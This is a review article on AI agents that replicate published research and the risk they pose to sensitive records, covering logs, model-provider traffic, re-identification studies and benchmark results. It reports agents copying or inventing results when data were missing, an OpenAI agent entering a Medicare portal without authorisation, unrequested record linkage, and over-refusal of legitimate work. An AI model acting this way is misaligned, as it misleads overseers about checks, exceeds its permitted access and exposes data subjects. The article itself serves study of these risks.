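# Automated replication of published research by AI agents: exposure of sensitive data and leaks through intermediate outputs

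## What automated replication is and why it might expose data

Automated replication is the use of AI agents to check published research by repeating it. Given a paper, an agent obtains the data and code, repeats the statistical analysis and reports whether its results match the published numbers. Much of this research is about people, such as patients, pupils or survey respondents, and repeating it usually requires the individual records behind the published tables. The agent opens these records, copies them and writes text about them, and some of this material may be sent to other computers. Human replicators handle the same records, so the question is what further risk automation adds.

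### Reproduction, replication and agents

Researchers in different fields use "replication" differently. Reproduction means rerunning or rebuilding a study's analysis on the same data to see whether the results match. Replication in the strict sense means testing the study's claim on new data. This distinction follows the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). An older, looser sense survives in "replication package", the code, data and instructions that authors deposit with a paper. Rerunning such a package tests reproducibility, as Xu and Yang point out in *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026). "Automated replication" is a similarly loose term that covers both reproduction and strict replication.

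Reproduction can take three forms: rerunning the authors' code, writing new code from the paper's description, or trying other reasonable analytical choices to see whether the result holds. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) takes this division from earlier work in economics. All three forms need the original data.

In an invented hospital study, researchers want to know whether patients discharged at a weekend are more likely to return within thirty days than those discharged on a weekday. Their dataset has one row for each of 12,000 admissions, with a patient number in place of the name, a date of birth, a postcode, a diagnosis, the dates of admission and discharge, and whether the patient returned. A cleaning script turns birth dates into ages, drops children and deletes duplicate rows. The analysis is a single regression, a statistical model that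 estimates how the chance of return differs between weekend and weekday discharges among patients of similar age and diagnosis. The paper prints one table with the estimated differences (coefficients), their margins of uncertainty (standard errors) and the number of admissions. A reproduction would rerun the analysis on the same 12,000 rows, while a replication would need records of different patients from another hospital.

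A language model on its own only outputs text. *Large language model-based agents for automated research reproducibility* (Dobbins, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model becomes an agent when developers wrap it in software that lets it work in turns and use tools such as a code interpreter or web search. The model proposes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to propose the next command. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classes a system as a research agent if the system, rather than a human, chooses the next action. An agent can therefore run commands that open the patient file without a person approving each one, although some developers build in the option to require approval.

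Dobbins and colleagues also report a real case much like the hospital example. They had a team of agents try to reproduce five studies of Alzheimer's disease, using clinical records that 35 US research centres had collected on more than 40,000 participants. As far as they could tell, none of the studies had public code. The agents wrote their own programs from the abstracts, methods sections and descriptions of the variables.

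### Why researchers want the check

Published results are wrong often enough to make checking worthwhile. In *Computational Reproducibility and Robustness of Empirical Economics and Political Science Research* (2026), Brodeur, Ankel-Peters and colleagues tried to reproduce the analyses of 110 recent articles. They found that over 85% of the published claims were computationally reproducible and 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant in robustness checks. All the articles came from journals that require authors to share data and code, so both rates may be lower in fields where sharing is rare.

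Replication sometimes uncovers errors with large consequences. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. Reinhart and Rogoff's 2010 paper on public debt and growth became central to arguments for austerity, but a graduate student's replication later traced its main result to a spreadsheet error, omitted observations and an unusual weighting of countries. In 2009, Baggerly and Coombes reconstructed the computations behind gene-expression signatures meant to guide cancer treatment and found misaligned samples and mislabelled data, which in some cases put patients directly at risk.

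Manual checking is slow. Two members of Kubota and colleagues' team spent about 45 hours reproducing three tables and a figure from one sociology paper by hand, while the model fees for the automated attempt came to about $55. Refusing replication wherever the data describe people could therefore leave mistakes undetected in medicine and social policy, where they can hurt the people whose records the refusal protects. The National Academies asked journals to ensure that computational results are reproducible "to the extent ethically and legally possible", a phrase that leaves the limit undefined.

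### Open, restricted and withheld data

Anyone may download open data. Statistical offices make such files safe mostly by removing detail. For example, the US Census Bureau's public file from the American Community Survey holds only a small sample of the responses (Bailie and Gong, 2025, *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*). Restricted data are available only to approved people, under stated conditions. Withheld data are missing from the replication package, perhaps because a company owns them or privacy rules forbid their release. Authors sometimes withhold only part of their data. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of survey cheating whose repository contains the German sample but not the American one.

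Data are sensitive if their exposure could harm the people or organisations they describe, or anyone else. Even an openly available file can be sensitive if its publisher misjudged what it reveals. Custodians try to prevent disclosure, which happens when someone learns a fact about a person or organisation from released material and isn't entitled to know it.

A data use agreement is a contract that sets who may use a dataset, for what purpose, and where. The custodian relies on the user to follow it. Bailie and Gong observe that once registered users have downloaded a file, a statistical office has no direct control over how they store or share it.

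A secure research environment, also known as a trusted research environment or data enclave, is a closed computing system where approved researchers analyse data they cannot take out. It may be a physical room or a remote server, such as the Australian Bureau of Statistics' DataLab. The data custodian vets researchers and their projects, and reviews results before they leave. These controls let researchers see far more detailed records than any public file contains.

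### A run on the hospital study

Suppose a journal editor asks an agent to reproduce the hospital study, and the hospital let the authors deposit the full dataset. The agent begins with the paper, which contains no individual records. It extracts and saves a description of the method and the numbers it must match. Designs differ on whether the agent may see those numbers. Kohler and colleagues give their agent an empty copy of the results table so that it cannot copy the answers.

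The agent gets the patient rows when it downloads the replication package from a repository such as the Harvard Dataverse. It stores a local copy and reads the accompanying instructions to find out which files matter. Kohler and colleagues have a model select the least processed version of the data available. In the hospital study, that would be the raw admissions file with full dates of birth, even if the package also held a cleaned file with only ages.

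The agent then installs the statistical language, add-on packages and versions that the analysis needs. This step involves no patient data, and the agent records only what it installed. Around this stage, though, many agents look at the data to learn their format. Kubota and colleagues' system runs its analysis code on the local machine, but it first sends the column names and the first five rows of data to OpenAI, whose model writes the code. They used a public survey, but the first five rows of the hospital file would reveal the birth dates, postcodes and diagnoses of up to five patients.

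When the agent runs the code, the program reads all 12,000 rows. The cleaning script writes a cleaned file and the regression writes a table. Automated systems tend to save more than the original authors did. Xu and Yang's workflow extracts the dataset behind the analysis into a separate file and logs every regression the code produces, with coefficients, standard errors and sample sizes. Alizadeh and colleagues instruct their agents to put all outputs in a new folder and never overwrite the originals. This is good practice for an audit, but it leaves two sets of patient-level files instead of one.

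The first attempt often fails. Alizadeh and colleagues list the usual causes, including scripts that point to a folder on the author's own computer, missing add-on packages, and functions that newer software versions have dropped. The agent reads the error message to find the fault. In Kubota and colleagues' system, the error report includes the message, the variable names and the dimensions of the table in memory. This information need not concern a particular patient, but error messages can reveal patient data. For example, a routine that fails on a malformed birth date will commonly print the date.

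The agent tries to fix the fault by editing the script or writing a new one, then runs it again. It may also print a few rows to see what a column contains. Kubota and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts at each table or figure. After each failed attempt, their program sent the earlier code back to the model with its error or a list of mismatches. Repeated attempts could leave several slightly different versions of the hospital's cleaned file.

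Comparing results with the published table requires only summary figures. Xu and Yang round each computed coefficient to the number of decimals in the paper and look for an exact match, so a computed 0.1834 would match a published 0.18. Kubota and colleagues ask the model for a discrepancy report that covers sample sizes, coefficients and standard errors. If a replication fails, this report can include figures that no author would have chosen to publish. In one of their failed attempts, the generated code treated most respondents' ethnicity as missing, so the regression ran on the 37 people who remained. The same error with the hospital data would leave statistics about a few dozen patients in a working file.

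At the end, the agent writes a report and a run log, which records its prompts, reasoning, commands and tool results. How much the log contains depends on the design. Alizadeh and colleagues ask for the commands, errors, fixes and outcome, whereas Dobbins and colleagues promised to share transcripts of everything their agents wrote and did. Fuller logs help outsiders reproduce a run. Ding and colleagues examined 24 autonomous research systems and found that only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to do so, and they want more disclosure of this kind. For the hospital study, a complete trace would include any patient rows the agent had printed.

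Replication on new data first requires a search for a dataset. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a test by Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, the agent searches the web for a suitable new dataset, writes its plan before the analysis, runs the code and then judges whether the original claim holds. The agent can read and change every file in its workspace. Another hospital's admissions records are unlikely to be on the open web, so replicating the example with new data would probably begin with a request to a second custodian.

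### The argument for added risk

The case that automated replication endangers sensitive data rests on five premises.

1. Agents can do this work at scale, and much of it needs record-level data, meaning a row for each person or event. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model over 4,452 replication packages from five journals. For 1,908 articles they also tested how far the result moves when a small amount of data is missing, which nobody can work out from a printed table. Their packages were already public, however, so the project does not show that agents reach restricted records in similar numbers.
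2. Such data stay sensitive after someone removes the names. A neighbour who knows a patient's age, postcode and week of admission might pick out the right row and read the diagnosis. Linking a nameless record to its owner in this way is re-identification.
3. The work creates copies and traces that can reach people not entitled to them. These include cleaned files, error messages, run logs and the text that goes to a model provider.
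4. Even summary results can reveal individuals. If only one patient in the hospital table has a given diagnosis, the return rate for that diagnosis is a fact about that patient.
5. Present rules and technical checks do not stop enough of this. Custodians wrote many of their contracts and review procedures with human researchers in mind.

A researcher who reproduces the hospital study by hand also downloads the file, saves cleaned versions and prints rows to the screen, and the records are just as easy to re-identify as those an agent copies. Critics' conclusion that automation adds risk beyond that of human replication therefore also requires that a single run expose more data than a researcher's work would, or that cheap runs lead to many more copies of the same records. Both are plausible. The agent may send rows to an outside company that a researcher using a desktop statistics program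 would never involve, and at $55 compared with 45 hours of labour, people will attempt checks that nobody would have paid for before. However, a custodian can confine an agent to a closed machine, record every command it issues and wipe its workspace afterwards, which is more control than most custodians have over a researcher's laptop.

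## What agents can reproduce, and what they do when data are withheld

The case for added risk rests on the premises that agents can repeat published analyses in large numbers and that much of this work needs record-level data. Large projects in economics and political science support the first premise, but almost all of them used files that anyone can download. There is much less evidence on restricted records. Researchers have also observed what agents do when the data they need are missing, with mixed results.

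### Large runs on public packages

Schwartz and colleagues ran the largest of these projects, on 4,452 economics packages for articles published since 2000. Their language model compared the recomputed results with the published ones and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, about 78% of the total.

A flag means only that a recomputed number differs from the printed one, and the mistake may be the model's rather than the authors'. Schwartz and colleagues treat the rerun partly as a test of whether the model has understood the original code. A newer version of the statistical software or an edit to the package after publication can also change a result. The computing for appendices was still incomplete when the team released these figures in September 2026, so the count may change.

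Papers that report many numbers are also more likely to be flagged. The 48 economics and political science papers that Kohler and colleagues studied had an average of 296 cells in their results tables. If each cell had an independent 0.5% chance of failing to match, a paper with 296 cells would have a 1 − 0.995²⁹⁶, or about 77%, chance of at least one mismatch. This is only an illustration, because real mismatches tend to cluster, since one wrong variable can change a whole table. Still, a flag rate of 78% is compatible with packages in which nearly every number is right.

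Xu and Yang applied a narrower test and found far fewer problems. They sampled 384 studies containing 3,382 statistical models from three political science journals, taking eight per journal for each year from 2010 to 2025. They compared only the coefficients in regression tables, and the workflow could make up to three rounds of repairs before giving a verdict. It could not run 133 of the studies because their materials were inaccessible. Of the other 251, 237 (94.4%) were fully reproducible. Xu and Yang attribute the failures almost entirely to missing or restricted data rather than bad code. They estimate that the share of papers that reproduce in full rose from 29.6% before the journals adopted transparency rules to 79.8% afterwards.

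In these fields, access to files limits automated reproduction more than the agents' ability does, so anyone who wants a higher reproduction rate has a reason to ask for the files that authors now withhold.

Once a package runs, further analysis takes little extra work. Schwartz and colleagues tested how results change when single observations are dropped. They also had the model speed up calculations, by more than a factor of ten in 496 articles, and devise extensions to the analysis in 923 articles. Xu and Yang ran a standard set of diagnostic tests on 92 studies that share a statistical method. A human replicator would usually stop after checking the published tables, but an agent can go on to produce results that the original authors never considered. Each of these results is a new statistic about the people in the data.

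Few large runs have used data from outside public packages. Schwartz and colleagues cite one by Muravyev (2026), who used a language model to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 finance articles directly from the underlying databases. He then re-estimated 1,005 of them on data from after the original sample period, so the project was a replication as well as a reproduction. Financial databases usually require a commercial licence, so this may be the closest anyone has come to large-scale automated replication on data held under contract. However, these databases mostly describe companies and prices rather than private individuals.

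### Reproduction without the authors' code

Many studies of patients have no public code, so an agent reproducing one must write its own. Kohler and colleagues gave agents the data and a description of the methods, but no code, from papers whose results human teams had already reproduced. The three best agents' coefficients had the same sign as the originals more than 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time. Most of the errors arose because the papers described their methods incompletely.

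Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, ran a larger test on 180 studies. For each study, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, one of its claims and a dataset, and asked it to write and run its own analysis five times. It produced no usable estimate for 11 studies. In the rest, it reached the original conclusion 80% of the time, but it recovered the size of the effect in only 24% of studies. An estimate counted as recovered if it was within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. An agent at this level would probably reproduce the hospital study's finding that patients discharged at weekends return more often, but it would often get a different result for how much more often.

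Human analysts also miss the original figures. For 82 of the studies, Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the model with researchers who had reanalysed the same papers. The model reached the original conclusion in 95% of these studies, and the humans did so in 83%. The model recovered the effect size in 40%, compared with 28% for the humans. This does not prove that the model was more accurate. It may have stayed closer to the original analysis because it was told to test the paper's own claim, while the human analysts were free to choose any defensible method.

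The same experiment suggests that data matter more than documentation. When Holtdirk and colleagues removed the methods section from each paper, the model still recovered 24% of effect sizes, and with only the abstract it recovered 22%. It did better on studies with the original data than on those with only data from a later replication. If a hospital withheld its patient file, a fuller account of its methods would therefore give an agent a poor substitute. GLM-5.1, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, recovered 31%, so a custodian can get results of this quality without an outside provider.

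*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports a less favourable result. The experiment's organisers randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce social science findings with different amounts of help from AI. According to the abstract, AI working autonomously reproduced 37% of results. AI assistance gave human teams no measurable advantage, and teams with it detected fewer major errors than teams without it. The teams used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. The organisers regard 37% as a lower bound on what AI can do, and later results from coding agents support this view.

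### Fields that rely on simulation

Agents do worse in sciences where reproducing a paper means building a simulation. PaperBench (2025), an early benchmark, tested whether agents could reproduce machine learning papers. The best agent scored 27%, compared with 41% for human experts.

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, optics, chemistry and robotics. An agent receives a paper and the specialised software, and must deliver a working program that regenerates the evidence for one of the paper's claims. Experts wrote weighted grading criteria for each task. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, earned 59.08% of the available credit on average. It scored above 90%, the threshold for full reproduction, on only 13 tasks (13.98%). None of the ten agents completed the hardest 71 tasks. On average the agents scored about 62% on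 building the models and on running them, but only 43% on showing that the output supported the claim.

These low scores are little reason to think patient data are safe. Simulating an antenna or a molecule involves no records of people, whereas studies of patients or pupils typically end in a regression, which agents handle much better.

### The Alzheimer's records

The Alzheimer's project by Dobbins and colleagues is the clearest case of agents working on clinical records. The data came from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), which shares them free with research groups. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One agent planned the work, another wrote code, and others interpreted the results or criticised the plan. A separate program with no language model ran the code. The researchers approved some of the main decisions and sent the agents back to work when they had skipped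 a result.

The agents received each study's abstract and methods section, descriptions of roughly 15 to 30 relevant data columns, and instructions on matters such as missing values. Dobbins and colleagues picked out 35 findings from the abstracts. A number counted as reproduced if it came within 1 of the original, and a statement such as "group A scored lower than group B" counted if it held in both analyses. The agents reproduced 25 of the 35 findings (71.4%). The average per study was lower, at 53.2%, because the agents did best on the studies with the most findings.

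The agents reproduced the direction of findings better than the numbers. In one study of patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment, 71.6% of White patients and 57.9% of Black patients also met a stricter statistical definition. The agents got 48.9% and 41.3%, partly because they left out an adjustment for age, sex and education. They did not use exactly the same statistical methods as the original paper in any of the five studies. Newer models would probably do better.

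The article says little about how the participants' data were handled. The software passed each agent's messages and the output of the code to all the other agents, so anything the code printed became input to GPT-4o. The agents had instructions to print patient counts at every step of the selection. Of 55 attempts to run code, 26 failed, often because of a wrong column name, and each failure led to another exchange with the model. The prompt in the appendix also contains three rows labelled as example NACC data. The rows have no participant number but include ages, visit dates, diagnostic codes and test scores. Dobbins and colleagues do not state whether they belong to real participants or are made up.

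The study shows that agents can work with thousands of patients' records and get partly correct results. But it covers five papers, compared with thousands in the economics project, so the premise that agents can work at scale on restricted medical data is still an extrapolation. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone identified a participant or that the researchers broke NACC's terms.

### Why checkers want the raw data

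A reproduction can start from the raw data or from the final dataset, which the authors have already cleaned. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a project by the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published social science. Sixty-seven teams of researchers tried to reproduce 64 recent articles from one psychology journal. They could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data.

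Missing files explain part of this gap. Complete raw data were available for only 46.3% of articles, compared with 74.6% for final datasets. But the teams also found mistakes in the early stages. Among the articles with at least one error or inconsistency, 23.8% had a problem with how the authors filtered the data or put together the sample.

Mistakes of this kind often can't be seen in the final dataset, because the excluded rows are no longer in it. Suppose the hospital's cleaning script was meant to drop children but also dropped 300 adults whose birth dates were in an unusual format. The cleaned file would still reproduce the published table exactly. A checker would need the original admissions file, with every patient's full date of birth, to find the error.

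A thorough check therefore conflicts with the usual privacy advice, which is to share no more detail than the task requires. Human checkers face the same conflict, but an automated system can resolve it by default. Kohler and colleagues' system, for example, favors the least processed data.

### Missing data, copied results and invented results

When data are missing, an agent should report that reproduction is impossible. Alizadeh and colleagues used SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 social science papers, to test whether agents do this. For 211 tasks, the package contains everything the agent needs, and the researchers had confirmed that three manual runs gave identical results. The other ten lack necessary data or code. Claude Code answered 93.4% of all tasks correctly, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, answered 62.1%. Both agents recognised the problem every time on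 the ten impossible tasks.

When Alizadeh and colleagues added the published article to the package, Claude Code's accuracy on the impossible tasks fell from 100% to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%. Each agent did every task three times, so Claude Code was correct in 19 of 30 runs and Codex in 27. When the agents failed, they tended to take the expected number from the article instead of reporting that they could not compute it. Ten tasks are too few to tell how often this would happen elsewhere, or whether Claude Code is really more prone to it.

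Kohler and colleagues saw the same behaviour in early versions of their system, in which agents could see the published results and often copied them. The researchers now give agents an empty table and check the code for numbers typed in directly rather than calculated from the data. Hiding the article altogether makes the task harder, because the article helps agents understand a confusing package. In Alizadeh and colleagues' test, Codex failed to produce an answer for 27.0% of papers when it did not have the article and 5.6% when it did.

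Copying a number from the paper does not expose anyone, but it can make a check look complete when nobody has carried it out. If the hospital had withheld its patient file, the agent could still copy the published results into a table for the journal editor, who might conclude that the records supported them. Refusing access protects the patients, but readers of the final report may not notice that access was refused.

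Agents sometimes invent results as well. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce 30 physics papers by writing the simulations from scratch. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall, and no agent completed any task to the required standard. In several tasks, an agent wrote a plausible simulation that crashed or ran too slowly, then filled the output files with values from a simplified formula or a hand-fitted curve instead of finding the fault. In one case, the agent built what looked like a complete simulation of a quantum system but produced the figures using decay formulas with constants it had typed in. The instructions explicitly forbade such shortcuts. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually lose track of early instructions during a long run.

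In these physics tasks the code had failed, whereas with restricted data the records would be missing, so it is only an inference that an agent would also invent data when a patient file is locked. The invented rows would not describe real patients, but they could mislead anyone who found them, and a custodian who found them in a public folder would have to work out whether they were a leak. Custodians sometimes publish artificial records as a safeguard, but they label them as artificial.

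Wu and colleagues use a stricter check against false results. After an agent finishes, they delete its output, rerun its program without network access, and credit only the results it produces again. They also require the raw output behind each reported number. The same check would work for the hospital study if the evaluator also had permission to use the patient file.

### The Medicare portal incident

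An agent that lacks data may also try to get them from a closed system. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent did this while researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, had not authorised the agent to go beyond the public pages, but it did so and retrieved both public and non-public data.

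According to the notice that OpenAI later sent to the agency, the agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient-level records, other personal information or passwords. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in September, while investigations were still under way. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". The portal holds non-sensitive information about the health service, as Coker (2026) notes in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, which limited what the agent could have found there.

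OpenAI took almost two months to notice the intrusion. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the message the next day and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

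In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and apologises for the incidents and its handling of them. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

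The agent was doing health research and had not been asked to replicate a study, but its situation was close to that of an agent looking for new data on which to test a published claim. It had a legitimate question, the public figures were not enough, and access to more detailed ones was blocked. An agent replicating the hospital study would begin with the same kind of search, quite possibly at the same kind of institution. This is one incident with an unreleased model, however, so it does not show how often a public product would behave this way.

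The reproduction benchmarks cannot supply that rate either. Alizadeh and colleagues blocked web search and access to outside folders, so their agents had nowhere else to look when the data were missing. Kohler and colleagues barred their agents from retrieving the original paper or package, and scanned every file path and web address the agents had used for violations. These precautions are sensible in an experiment, but they mean that the perfect score on the impossible tasks came from agents in a closed workspace. Replication on new data, as in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, requires an agent that can search the open web.

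## Why research data stay sensitive after names are removed

Medical datasets rarely contain names, but a few known facts about a patient are often enough to find the right row. An agent that copies rows into a log or sends them to another company can therefore harm patients.

### Direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers

A direct identifier, such as a name, a home address or a health service number, points to one person on its own. A quasi-identifier, such as birth month, sex, postcode or the date of an operation, is an attribute that many people share but that helps to single someone out when combined with others. Pseudonymised data carry a code in place of the direct identifiers, and anyone who holds the key can turn the code back into a name. Re-identification means finding the name without the key, by matching quasi-identifiers to facts from other sources.

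The invented hospital file is pseudonymised, but it keeps several quasi-identifiers, and even a few can be enough to identify a patient. In 2000 Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out 87% of the US population, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues recount in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026).

*Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) describes two ways to de-identify a dataset under US health privacy law (HIPAA). The data holder can remove 18 listed kinds of information, or an expert can certify that the risk of re-identification is minimal. HIPAA then no longer applies to the data, although other legal or ethical limits may. Removing the listed information may still leave identifying details, such as an unusual illness or accident that a patient's neighbours might remember.

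UK Biobank holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers. Besides removing names, it withholds exact birth dates, rare occupations, free-text notes and the identity of the admitting hospital, and it blurs faces in brain scans, according to the oversight committee's report that UK Biobank (2026) published in June. It gives locations only on request, as a one-kilometre grid square or a small census area, and widens the square to ten kilometres where few people live. Some quasi-identifiers remain. In April 2026 the technology minister told parliament that the de-identified data could include gender, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status and lifestyle habits, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*.

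One common measure of this exposure is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if each combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k records. With k = 5, someone who knows a patient's age, sex and postcode will find either no matching row or at least five. The hospital could achieve this by replacing birth dates with ten-year age bands and postcodes with regions, then deleting any rows still in groups smaller than five.

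k-anonymity makes it harder to pick out a row, but it does not limit what someone can learn from a group of rows. If all five matching patients had taken an overdose, a neighbour would learn the diagnosis without knowing which row was the right one. The guarantee also covers only the columns that the custodian counted as quasi-identifiers. If the custodian left out the discharge date and a colleague remembers it, the five candidates may shrink to one. Two tables can each be k-anonymous and still single someone out together. UK Biobank guards against a similar problem by never giving one project both kinds of location, because the borders of the two areas could reveal where someone lives.

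Stronger blurring can also remove details that a reproduction needs. If the hospital rounded every date to the month, nobody could check which patients had gone home on a weekend.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a study has 400,000 participants, about half of them women, with births spread evenly over 400 months, or about 33 years. About 500 women then share each birth month. Suppose also that one participant in 5,000 had a particular operation in a particular month, independent of age and sex. For a woman who had that operation, the chance that none of the other 499 women with her birth month had it too is (1 − 1/5,000)⁴⁹⁹, or about 90%. Someone who knew her sex, her birth month, and which operation she had and when could probably identify her record without her name.

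The chance of a unique match depends heavily on how rare the operation is. If one participant in 500 had it, the expected number of other matching participants rises to 1 and the chance of a unique match falls to about 37%. A second known fact, such as the month of another hospital visit, would often leave only one match.

The searcher also needs to know that the woman took part in the study. Suppose the participants make up a fiftieth of the people of their age in the country. About five other women nationwide would then share her birth month and operation, so if the searcher had no idea whether she had volunteered, a single matching record would have only about a one in six chance of being hers. But relatives and colleagues may well know that she did. It is even easier to know who is in the hospital file, because it covers every admission. Anyone who knows that a neighbour was a patient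 there at the time knows that the neighbour has a row in the file.

### The Guardian's test and the dispute over it

The Guardian tried such a match on real data in March 2026. Researchers had accidentally posted UK Biobank files online, including one with hospital diagnoses and dates for over 400,000 participants. With one volunteer's consent, the newspaper found her record using her month and year of birth and details of one operation.

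Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, replied in a letter to participants that the charity had no evidence of anyone being "unwillingly identified" in 14 years of sharing data, and that the files contained no names, addresses, exact birth dates or NHS numbers. He accepted that nobody can remove the risk completely, but said a searcher would need specific, matching information from another source and would have to know whom it described. The volunteer had supplied that information herself, so Collins did not consider the test a failure of confidentiality. He advised participants to be careful about revealing specific details about themselves on social media or websites.

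Privacy researchers Rocher and Morley responded in the BMJ with *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, which accused UK Biobank of downplaying the exposure. They pointed out that individual records are often unique in datasets with common demographic and health attributes, even when the dataset is incomplete, and that the Guardian had needed only "two easily known facts". They also cited guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, which treats data as personal if someone could re-identify the people in it using public resources and standard investigative techniques, whatever the custodian has removed.

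Neither side disputes that the Guardian found the right record in a file without names. They disagree about how easily an outsider could obtain the facts needed for the match. Collins regards these facts as private information that a participant would have to give away, while Rocher and Morley think other people often know them. They also disagree about whether a custodian should judge its safeguards by the harm it has detected or by what someone could do with the data.

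One test with a willing volunteer cannot show how often a stranger would succeed. The absence of known victims is also weak evidence of safety, because someone who looked up a colleague's record would have no reason to tell UK Biobank. In June, the charity's own oversight committee acknowledged that the size of the risk is unknown, finding "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" on the subject. It called for outside research that takes account of rare diseases, remote postcodes, participants' social media habits and the latest AI models. Yet the letter that opens the same report tells participants that researchers receive no "indirectly identifiable information". Its examples are rare occupations and free text, but birth month and the date of an operation are also indirect identifiers.

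The risk also varies by type of data, because a unique record identifies a person only once someone finds a match for it. A genome is about as distinctive as a record can be, but UK Biobank considers the practical risk relatively small, since someone would need a second sequence from the same person with a name attached. In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Jwa, 2026), experts rated 34 kinds of brain-imaging data, from research scans to summary tables. Their ratings suggest that 38–67% of these kinds could be shared with minimal restrictions, subject to safeguards suited to the setting. The ratings are judgements, not tests of re-identification, but they are a reason to treat some files without names as less risky than others.

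### What AI agents have changed

Finding the matching facts used to take a skilled investigator hours, which protected most people in practice. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models weaken this protection mainly by cutting the cost, since a good investigator would recognise the same clues. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles, and removed the direct identifiers from descriptions of them. Agents with web access correctly named 226 of the 338 (67%), and 90% of the names they offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had not hidden their identities, so people who guard theirs would probably be harder to find.

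Location data gave a similar result. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, recruited 43 people in Switzerland and simulated phone location records around their real home and work addresses. Using only public sources, the AI agents correctly named 18 people and gave one wrong name. They found 72% of the 25 participants whom the researchers had judged fully identifiable from their own web searches. An attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average. In a 2007 study of 172 drivers, John Krumm named about 5% using a simple address lookup. The comparison is loose because Krumm used real location records from another country, and Thees and colleagues did not test human investigators on their simulated records.

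Most research data come as tables. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of whether AI agents can identify people in such data. The first repeated a well-known attack on film ratings released by Netflix. Given two of a person's ratings, with errors added, GPT-5 found the right record among 1,000 in 79.2% of cases, compared with 53.3% for Claude 4.5. A matching algorithm that specialists had designed for the purpose succeeded in 56.0% to 60.2% of cases, depending on its settings. With eight ratings, all three succeeded at least 97% of the time, so when clues are plentiful, the agents' main advantage is that nobody has to write the algorithm.

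The second experiment is closer to replication. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of small invented tables, one of them anonymised, and asked ordinary business questions, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Only one person appeared in both tables. Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 77% of cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%, although nobody had asked them to identify anyone. A privacy instruction cut Claude's rate to 7% with little loss in task performance. But when the user asked about a specific person, the same instruction made Claude refuse so much legitimate work that its task score fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

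Each table had only ten rows, and the researchers had planted the overlap, so these rates do not carry over to real files. However, replicating agents often have to join tables, and the experiment suggests that some may make identifying links while doing so.

Social scientists also share interviews, which contain many clues besides names. Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) linked six of 24 redacted interviews with scientists to particular people, and Lermen and colleagues later matched nine of 33 from the same collection. Neither could confirm every match, because the true identities are not public. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) avoided this problem by generating 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people. The best models identified the right person in about 48% of them. Without web search, three models could still identify the person in 15–28%, using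 only their training data. Disconnecting an agent from the internet therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

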